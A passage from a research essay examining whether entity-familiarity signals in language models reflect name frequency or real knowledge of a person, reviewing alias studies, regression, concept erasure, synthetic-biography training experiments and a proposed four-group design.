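For the same reason, clustering doesn't imply familiarity. Two unknown Wilson Browns, a judge and a plumber, could form two clean clusters because people write different things about judges and plumbers. Clusters depend on distances between hidden states, but a familiarity probe measures position along one direction, and all the clusters could have the same position along it. The data also had no unknown entities for comparison, since every entity came from Wikipedia and had at least five mentions.

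The study supports the fixed-string design because it shows that activations at the end of a shared name vary with the bearer, or at least with the context that identifies the bearer. A familiarity signal there could therefore vary too. For that test, putting a description before the name is better than repeating the sentence, because the first copy of a name makes the second familiar to the model.

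### One person, two names

The opposite design keeps the person fixed and changes the name. Stevie Wonder, for example, was born Stevland Hardaway Judkins. If a model has learned that both names refer to him, a knowledge signal should be about equally high for both, while a full-string signal should be much lower for the birth name.

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect answers, though not activations, in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They used Wikipedia's redirects, which send readers from an alternative name to the right article, to write questions about 14,672 facts under 30,560 names. Pythia-12B correctly said that David Guetta is a DJ, but called Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, an actor. It also said that the footballer José García Castro played baseball, but gave the right sport when asked about him by his nickname,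 Pepillo II.

In a preliminary test on 14,489 pairs of questions, Pythia-12B answered 7,106 correctly when the question used the usual name, but got about 40% of those wrong when it used the alternative. Across the 13 models in the main study, small changes in spelling or punctuation had much less effect than aliases and abbreviations.

Nishida and colleagues also compared how accuracy correlates with the frequency of the name in the question and with the entity's total frequency under all its names. In Pythia-12B, the partial correlation was 0.142 for the total, controlling for the name's frequency, and 0.074 for the name, controlling for the total. In the largest OLMo 2 model, the figures were 0.064 for the total and 0.083 for the name. These correlations are weak, but they suggest that what a model learns about someone under one name partly carries over to another. A familiarity signal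 might carry over in the same way. The study's name counts include only mentions of the right entity, whereas full-string frequency also includes namesakes.

The design requires checking that the model connects the two names. If it doesn't, "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" is an unknown person to the model, and both accounts predict a low signal. Pythia-12B did poorly when asked whether two names referred to the same entity. It accepted 33% of true pairs and rejected 71% of false ones, for a balanced accuracy of 52%.

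In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) developed a more careful check for 601 people with an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname. They ask the model each A-or-B question twice, swapping the meanings of the letters the second time. A pair counts as known only if both answers are correct, so the model can't pass by favoring one letter.

They also asked about pairs of different people. This was essential for Gemma 2 2B, one of the models in which Ferrando and colleagues found known-entity latents. With English questions and names in Latin letters, it accepted 98.1% of the true pairs but rejected only 41.5% of the false ones, so a check using only true pairs would have passed nearly every name. Qwen2.5-7B had the opposite bias, accepting 56.3% of true pairs and rejecting 99.6% of false ones.

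Comparing how strongly the model prefers "yes" on true and false pairs avoids much of this bias. When both names were in the Malayalam script, Qwen accepted only 5.3% of the true pairs. Yet its preference for "yes" ranked true pairs above false ones with an AUROC of 0.925, so it had much more information than its answers showed.

Some of that information may come from spelling. On names in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi, a classifier given only five features of the two strings, such as how many characters they shared, reached 93% balanced accuracy. Gopal and colleagues acknowledge that their probes can't separate knowledge of an identity from familiarity or learned spelling patterns. A fixed-person test would be safer if it used stage names that look nothing like the birth names and compared them with equally dissimilar false pairs.

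A small change to a name's spelling makes the string rarer, but it may also weaken the model's access to the person. Gopal and colleagues automatically converted Devanagari names to Latin letters, which cut their average length in Qwen from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4. The model's accuracy did not reliably recover until they used the person's usual Latin spelling, which the automatic conversions matched less than 5% of the time. If a familiarity signal fell after such a change, either the unfamiliar string or the lost connection to the person could be the cause, so each spelling needs its own check.

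### Which cells remain untested

A search of preprints found no study that measured a familiarity signal on common names that occur, as full names, about as often as celebrities' names. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* used obscure real names, but didn't select them for being common.

*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) comes close to testing whether a familiarity signal reflects name frequency or knowledge of the person. It asked models who wrote particular academic papers and trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token of each name they produced. The probe separated correct names from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.814 in Qwen3-32B and 0.818 in Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Many of the wrong names may well be ordinary combinations of common parts, but the labels record whether someone wrote the paper, so a famous researcher who didn't write it counts as wrong. The study also didn't match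 the names on frequency.

*Dreaming Up Authors* calls the separation modest, partly because the probe's average precision in Qwen was only 1.019 times the baseline. That ratio understates the separation, because 97.3% of the names were wrong and even a perfect probe could have reached only $1/0.973$, or 1.028, times the baseline.

For the other cells, the closest measurements of activations are also indirect:

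| Test | Closest measurement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Common name, no known bearer, matched full-string count | Wilson Brown, a single example in Gemma | Untested |
| Famous people with rare and common names, matched on full-string count | Famous names in general, without this matching | Untested |
| Person whom text rarely names but describes in detail | None found | Untested |
| One name, famous and unknown bearers | Sakata and colleagues' clusters, which don't measure familiarity | Untested |
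| One person, two names | Che and Li's comparison of usual names with rare aliases | Partly tested |

Che and Li's rare aliases lowered both the known-entity latent's activation and answer accuracy, and some of their examples were not people but things such as video games. A result for people would need pairs of names that the model demonstrably connects to the same person, and the model would have to answer equally well under either name.

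## Controlling frequency by statistics, intervention and training data

Researchers may not find enough people who are rarely named in text but described in detail to fill a matched set, or enough minor celebrities with ordinary names. If they can't match names perfectly, they can instead estimate the contributions of frequency and knowledge with a regression, remove frequency information from the hidden states, or train a model on text in which they control how often each name appears and which facts accompany it.

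### A regression on frequency and knowledge

A regression estimates how much the signal changes with each property when the others stay the same:

$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log F + \beta_2 \log C_{\text{first}} + \beta_3 \log C_{\text{last}} + \beta_4 T + \beta_5 K + \varepsilon$$

Here $F$ is the full-string frequency, the two $C$ terms are the component frequencies, $T$ is the number of tokens in the name, $K$ is the share of questions about the person that the model answers correctly, and $\varepsilon$ is what the other terms don't explain. The equation uses logs because going from 10 mentions to 100 probably matters about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. PMI needs no separate term because the three counts already determine it.

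The coefficient of most interest is $\beta_5$, the effect of knowledge among names with the same frequencies and token count. If $K$ has a standard deviation of 1, the variance of its estimate is roughly

$$\text{var}(\hat\beta_5) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,(1 - r^2)}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $\varepsilon$, $n$ is the number of names and $r$ is the correlation between knowledge and frequency. (With several frequency terms, $r^2$ is the share of the variation in $K$ that they explain together.) The factor $1/(1-r^2)$ is the price of the correlation. The table shows it for $\sigma = 1$:

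| Correlation between frequency and knowledge | Variance multiplied by | Standard error with 200 names | Names needed for a standard error of 0.072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.072 | 200 |
| 0.6 | 1.56 | 0.088 | 300 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 0.162 | 1,010 |

If the true effect of knowledge were 0.2, it would be 2.8 standard errors from zero in the first row and only 1.2 in the last. For the same precision, a balanced set therefore needs about a fifth as many names as one in which frequency and knowledge correlate at 0.9.

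More names solve only part of the problem, because a short quiz is a noisy measure of knowledge. Suppose the signal perfectly tracks knowledge and frequency contributes nothing to it, but half of the variation in quiz scores is noise. If frequency and knowledge had a correlation of 0.9, the regression would give frequency a coefficient of 0.76 and the quiz score 0.23 (both per standard deviation), because frequency would predict what the model knows better than the quiz does. Adding names would make these estimates more precise but would not remove the bias. At a correlation of 0.2, the coefficients would be 0.10 and 0.69, so balancing the names to weaken the correlation also reduces this error.

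A researcher who builds the balanced set by looking for frequent names with low quiz scores will disproportionately select people the model knows something about but whose quiz questions it happened to miss. It is safer to select people with one quiz and measure their $K$ with another. The agreement between the two quizzes also shows how noisy the scores are, so the researcher can correct for the noise.

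Inaccurate frequency counts cause the opposite error, leading researchers to attribute too much of the signal to knowledge. Pageviews are therefore a poor substitute for counts from the training text. Mozafari and colleagues' counts for people in OLMo 3's training text would be a good starting point. *LMEnt* provides more detailed data, along with models of up to 1 billion parameters. The models were trained on 3.6 billion tokens, in which 400 million mentions are labeled with more than 7 million entities. With these labels, a researcher could enter mentions of the person and mentions of namesakes as separate terms. Each model was also saved every 1,000 training steps, so researchers can compare the same name before and after the model has trained on more text about the person. The name's spelling and token count stay the same, so they can't explain a change in the signal.

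If the quiz is noisy, controlling for how often the name appears together with a fact would understate the effect of knowledge, because the model learns the fact from those co-occurrences. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) computed partial correlations between answer accuracy and three popularity measures, each controlling for the other two, and this co-occurrence count had the strongest correlation.

### A frequency-only baseline

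Most studies of familiarity signals report a probe's AUROC without showing how well frequency alone would do. A simple check is to train a second classifier on the same names, using only each name's frequency and number of tokens as inputs. If this classifier reaches 0.93 and the probe 0.95, the probe's result is weak evidence of anything beyond frequency, but if the classifier reaches only 0.60, the probe must be using information other than frequency and token count.

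The closest published comparison uses pageviews. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) tried to predict how many questions about a subject a model would answer correctly, using only its hidden states at the end of the subject's name. They took 3,472 subjects from PopQA, including people, films and football clubs, and wrote an average of 5.3 questions about each. Their probe averaged the hidden state over three layers about three-quarters of the way through the model, took a weighted sum of the result and passed it through a sigmoid. They tested the probe on subjects held out from training.

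Across six models, the probe's predictions correlated with answer accuracy at about 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for pageviews. These are separate correlations, but they imply a minimum for a joint analysis. If the probe correlates with accuracy at $a$ and pageviews at a smaller $b$, the probe's partial correlation, controlling for pageviews, is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{a^2 - b^2}{1 - b^2}}$$

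however closely the probe and pageviews correlate with each other. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, $a$ was 0.64 and $b$ was 0.27, so the partial correlation is at least 0.60. The probe clearly adds something to raw pageviews.

Raw pageviews are a weak baseline, however, because a few subjects have so many that they dominate the correlation. In a footnote, Gottesman and Geva also take the log of pageviews and apply thresholds. The probe still did better in nearly every case. The exception was a test on biographies written by Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on LLaMA, where the correlation between pageviews and factual accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.65, against 0.66 for the probe. In that test, the probe's partial correlation with accuracy, controlling for pageviews, is guaranteed only to be at least 0.15. Counts from the training text might predict accuracy better than pageviews do, so the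 study shows that the probe predicts accuracy beyond one measure of popularity, but not whether it does so beyond name frequency.

The probe may also rely on the type of subject. Gottesman and Geva converted hidden states into scores for the words in each model's vocabulary. Words such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" raised the predicted accuracy, while word fragments and abbreviations lowered it. Pythia 12B answered 60% of the questions about Aston Villa correctly, against an average of 35%. A probe that had learned that models do well on football clubs would predict some of this difference without detecting any knowledge of Aston Villa in particular. The regression should therefore include the type of subject, or cover only people in one profession.

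Gottesman and Geva also changed LLaMA 2 7B's knowledge by training it further on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. Accuracy on those subjects rose by 0.16 on average and the probe's score by 0.18. The paragraphs repeated each name along with the facts, so either the repetition or the facts could have raised the probe's score.

The extra training also lowered accuracy on some other subjects. The researchers picked out 85 whose accuracy had fallen, from 0.50 to 0.24 on average, although their probe scores had hardly moved (0.46 before and 0.49 after). They then copied the hidden states for each subject's name from an intermediate layer to the second-to-last layer, skipping the layers in between, and accuracy returned almost to its old level. The model still had the facts, and the probe's score was consistent with that. But a frequency signal would have stayed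 constant too, because extra training on somebody else doesn't change how often a name appeared in the original text.

Later work doesn't settle whether these signals reflect name frequency or knowledge of the person either. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* also controlled only for pageviews. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that methods based on internal states poorly distinguish correct answers from wrong ones that rest on a real association with the subject (AUROCs of about 0.48 to 0.69 in LLaMA). It concludes that internal states mainly reflect the recall of stored information, whether or not the answer is true. Frequent exposure to the name might produce a similar pattern.

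### What control tasks add

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether probes for parts of speech detected grammatical information in a model or just memorised words. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used that label for every occurrence of the word. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one.

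On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe predicted real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and random ones with 71.2%. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The network was barely more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. Memorising was also easier from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and names could likewise be easier to memorise from early layers.

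*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the random labels make the task unnatural, since a word like "love" always gets the same label even though it can be a noun or a verb. Selectivity is still used, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

For a familiarity probe, the equivalent is to label names "known" or "unknown" at random and test the probe on the same names in new sentences. Testing on new names serves much of the same purpose, provided that they don't share surnames with the training names. If they do, a researcher can assign the random labels to surnames, so that every Jordan gets the same label, and measure how well the probe does by recognising surnames alone. None of these tests controls for frequency. A probe that reads frequency from the hidden state doesn't need to memorise anything, so it will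 work on new names and fail on random labels, just as a probe for knowledge would.

### Erasing frequency from the hidden state

If a hidden state contains frequency in a form that a linear probe can read, a researcher can take it out and see whether the familiarity signal survives. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that does this with the smallest possible change to the hidden states. For a single number such as log frequency, it amounts to two steps. The first is to fit the best linear prediction of log frequency from the hidden state $x$; call this prediction $\hat z$, measured from its average. The second is to subtract from each number in the hidden state the part that rises and falls with the prediction:

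$$x' = x - \frac{\text{cov}(x, \hat z)}{\text{var}(\hat z)}\,\hat z$$

Afterwards, no component of $x'$ is linearly correlated with log frequency across the names used for fitting. The researcher then trains a new familiarity probe on $x'$ and compares its AUROC with that of the original probe.

The frequency direction has to come from names at the layer in question. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found a direction for word frequency in the vectors with which a model scores possible next words, but the hidden states just before that stage were barely aligned with it. In BERT, their average cosine with it was 0.08 in absolute value, where 0 means no alignment. However, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites a finding that a few unusually large numbers in token representations correlate strongly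 with how often the token appeared in training.

The correlation between frequency and knowledge complicates erasure as well as regression. Suppose a hidden state encodes frequency and knowledge perfectly and separately, and the two correlate at 0.9. Erasing frequency also removes the part of the knowledge encoding that correlates with it, so what remains correlates with knowledge at only $\sqrt{1 - 0.81} \approx 0.44$. Someone who saw the probe's performance collapse could easily conclude, mistakenly, that it had been detecting frequency. If frequency and knowledge correlated at only 0.2, what remained after erasure would still correlate with knowledge at 0.98.

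One solution is to fit the eraser only on names the model knows nothing about, ranging from common names with no known bearer to invented ones. Knowledge hardly varies within this group, so it can't get mixed into the direction the eraser removes. The researcher then applies the eraser to famous names too. Removal is no longer guaranteed for those names, but what the eraser removes is much more likely to be frequency.

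A signal that survives erasure is also ambiguous, because *LEACE* removes only linear information. If the signal appears only above 1,000 mentions, erasing log frequency may not remove it. Dividing the names into ten frequency bands and erasing membership of each band would be a stricter test.

Later layers can rebuild information erased at an earlier one. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) erased information about the apparent size of objects after an early block of the model. Within one attention step, a linear probe could read it almost as well as before, presumably because the model could work it out from other information. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which studies a time-series model and uses "frequency" to refer to waves, addresses this by erasing at selected layers in order. It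 fits each new eraser while the earlier ones are running, so that the new one removes whatever has been rebuilt.

Any erasure damages the hidden state a little, so it needs a control. The astronomy study fitted the same eraser to shuffled labels, and the property stayed readable. *LEACE* removed random directions, which had little or no effect on next-word prediction, while removing part-of-speech information made it much worse. For names, a better control would be to erase another real property unrelated to fame, such as the length of the first name.

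Erasure tests what information the signal depends on. Steering experiments on Gemma models in 2024 and 2026 showed that a direction can affect refusals, but they did not show whether the direction measures frequency or knowledge. Steering with a frequency direction fitted only on unknown names would help distinguish the two. If this changed refusals as much as steering with the familiarity direction at the same strength, the refusals would depend at least partly on frequency.

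### Models trained on invented people

Writing the training text is the most direct way to break the link between frequency and knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a unique full name drawn from fixed lists of first, middle and last names. Each person also had a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Each biography had six sentences, with the full name in the first and pronouns in the rest. The researchers trained small models from scratch on the biographies, taught them to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

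| Text about each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One biography in a fixed wording | 9.7% |
| Five biographies in different wordings, facts in the same order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different wordings and orders | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li kept the training settings the same, so the names presumably appeared about equally often in every row. The models' ability to answer questions depended on how the text presented the facts. Even a larger model trained on each fixed biography 1,350 times could answer almost nothing about people outside the question set.

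Such a person is almost a case of a frequent name without knowledge, except that the model had memorised the text and could recite the biography word for word if given the opening. It had tied each fact to the preceding sentences instead of to the name. The researchers confirmed this by giving the model only the person's name and training a linear classifier to read the six attributes from its last layer. The classifier's accuracy closely followed the share of questions the model could answer. That makes it a useful measure of knowledge for studies of familiarity, because it has to recover specific facts and can't succeed just by detecting that a name is frequent.

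In another experiment, the full name replaced pronouns in every sentence, so each name appeared six times per biography while the facts stayed the same. With one fixed biography per person, a probe placed before the first fact could predict the start of the birth city's name for 52.1% of people, up from 5.9%. Higher name frequency can therefore itself produce more knowledge, at least when each extra mention is next to a fact.

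A further experiment added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them had not changed. The study didn't measure a familiarity signal for the original people in both models, which would test what the signal tracks. Adding the celebrities should raise the signal if it tracks knowledge, but leave it about the same if it tracks full-string frequency. Because the celebrities would also change the model in other ways, the comparison would need control names that appeared in neither training set.

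### Unseen people and unequal exposure

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used similar biographies to track learning over time. Their standard model had 44 million parameters and was trained on biographies of about 64,000 people. Training ran for 16,000 steps with 128 biographies each, or roughly 32 biographies per person. Every sentence included the person's full name, so each name appeared about 190 times.

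The model first learned which cities and universities were common overall. It then went through a long plateau, doing no better than an ideal guesser who knew nothing about any individual, before it began to learn facts about particular people. During the plateau, name counts rose steadily while knowledge stayed near zero. The attention pattern that gathers the parts of a name into its last token had already formed within the first few hundred steps. A familiarity signal present during the plateau would therefore be very unlikely to reflect knowledge.

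Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who didn't appear in the training text. As soon as it began to learn facts about the people in that text, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about the others. It was still less confident about unseen people than seen ones, which the researchers take as a sign that such errors are partly detectable. The unseen people's names probably came from the same lists. If so, their first names and surnames were just as frequent, and component frequency can't explain the gap in confidence. The gap could come from the frequency of the full name or from knowledge, because every mention of a seen person's name came with a fact. It was measured in the model's output probabilities, so it needn't correspond to a single direction in the activations.

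In another run, 8,000 of 128,000 people were "celebrities" who appeared eight times as often as the rest. Each celebrity had about 89 biographies, and each of the others had about 11. The model answered correctly about the celebrities but was only around 50% accurate about the others, so knowledge rose with frequency, much as it does in real text.

The less famous group is more useful for separating frequency from knowledge. All 120,000 people in it had the same chance of appearing in the training data, but the model had learned only some of their facts. If a familiarity signal were higher for the people whose facts the model had learned, frequency could explain little of the difference. A researcher would need the exact counts, since chance alone would give some people 7 biographies and others 15.

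Other synthetic datasets also tie mentions of a name to statements of fact, which is what makes these results ambiguous. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), every template combines the name with an attribute, so the number of mentions equals the number of facts stated. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) differs slightly, because it gave 2,000 invented people one biography each and 1,000 of them a second that contradicted the first. Those 1,000 names appear more often, but some facts about them remain unresolved in the text.

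### Frequency before facts

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied the frequency of names in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. They asked a model to compare two entities, for example whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is larger, but France appears more often in the training text, so a model that favours frequent names will get this wrong.

They trained models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text plus a small share of comparison sentences. At each saved checkpoint, they fitted a regression that predicted the model's choice from the ratio of the two names' counts so far, the ratio of the true values, and a general preference for the first or last option. They then dropped one term at a time and recorded how much worse the predictions became. (This method can understate two terms that overlap, because each can stand in for the other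 when it is missing.)

Early in training, the choices followed frequency. Later they followed position, and finally the true values, provided the text contained enough comparison sentences. When Chan and colleagues selected text in which all countries appeared about equally often, frequency affected the early choices much less and correct comparisons emerged sooner. They admit that selecting different passages may also have changed the topics, for instance by removing text on US politics.

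The same order appeared in OLMo 2, which had no special comparison sentences. At the earliest checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including 8 of the 9 that asked for the smaller value, where picking the more frequent name is usually wrong. Reversing the question is a good control because it changes how frequency relates to the right answer but keeps the same names.

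These results concern the models' choices, and Chan and colleagues leave to future work whether anything inside the models represents entity frequency. But the results suggest that a model can use frequency well before it can use facts. A familiarity signal in a finished model might have started as a signal of frequency and later come to partly reflect knowledge. Researchers could check this at successive training checkpoints.

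### The experiment that would separate them

A decisive version would give some names many mentions and no facts, and others few mentions and many facts. It could have four groups, with the names assigned at random:

| Group | Mentions of the full name | Facts in the text | Signal of full-string frequency | Signal of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often named, described | 1,000 | The same six facts, in varied wording | High | High |
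| Often named, not described | 1,000 | None | High | Low |
| Seldom named, described | 50 | Six facts after each mention | Lower | High |
| Seldom named, not described | 50 | None | Lower | Low |

The third group is feasible because a biography can use the name once and pronouns afterwards. Fifty such biographies would state 300 facts, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned well from biographies of this kind. Using every first name and surname equally often in each group would control for the frequency of the names' parts.

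The researcher would train a probe on the first and last groups, which differ in both mentions and facts, as the names do in most existing studies. The probe's scores for the middle two groups would then show what it had learned. If the often-named people without facts scored higher, the probe would be relying mainly on frequency. Because the researcher assigns mentions and facts independently, noise in a quiz can't cause the effect of one to be attributed to the other. The researcher would still need to check that the model has learned the facts about people in the third group.

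The hardest part is writing text that names people without giving facts about them. If the second group's names appeared only in attendance lists, the signal might reflect the difference between lists and biographies. Ordinary biography sentences could be used instead, with new facts chosen at random each time, so that the same person comes from Princeton in one sentence and Tulsa in the next. These sentences would look like those in the other groups, but the model would have no consistent facts to learn. However, it might then represent these people as having contradictory biographies, so it would be best to run both versions.

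A non-exhaustive search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that trained a model this way and measured a familiarity signal in it.

A small model trained only on biographies may also develop a different signal from the one in Gemma or Claude, and it has not learned to refuse to answer. Training an existing open model further on the four groups would be closer to the original question. The names would have to be new to the model but look ordinary. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) combined English first names with Chinese surnames to avoid real people, and a model could learn to recognise that pattern. The additional training is also risky, because Zucchet and colleagues found that training on new people quickly damaged their model's knowledge of the old ones. Mixing in the old biographies only partly prevented this.
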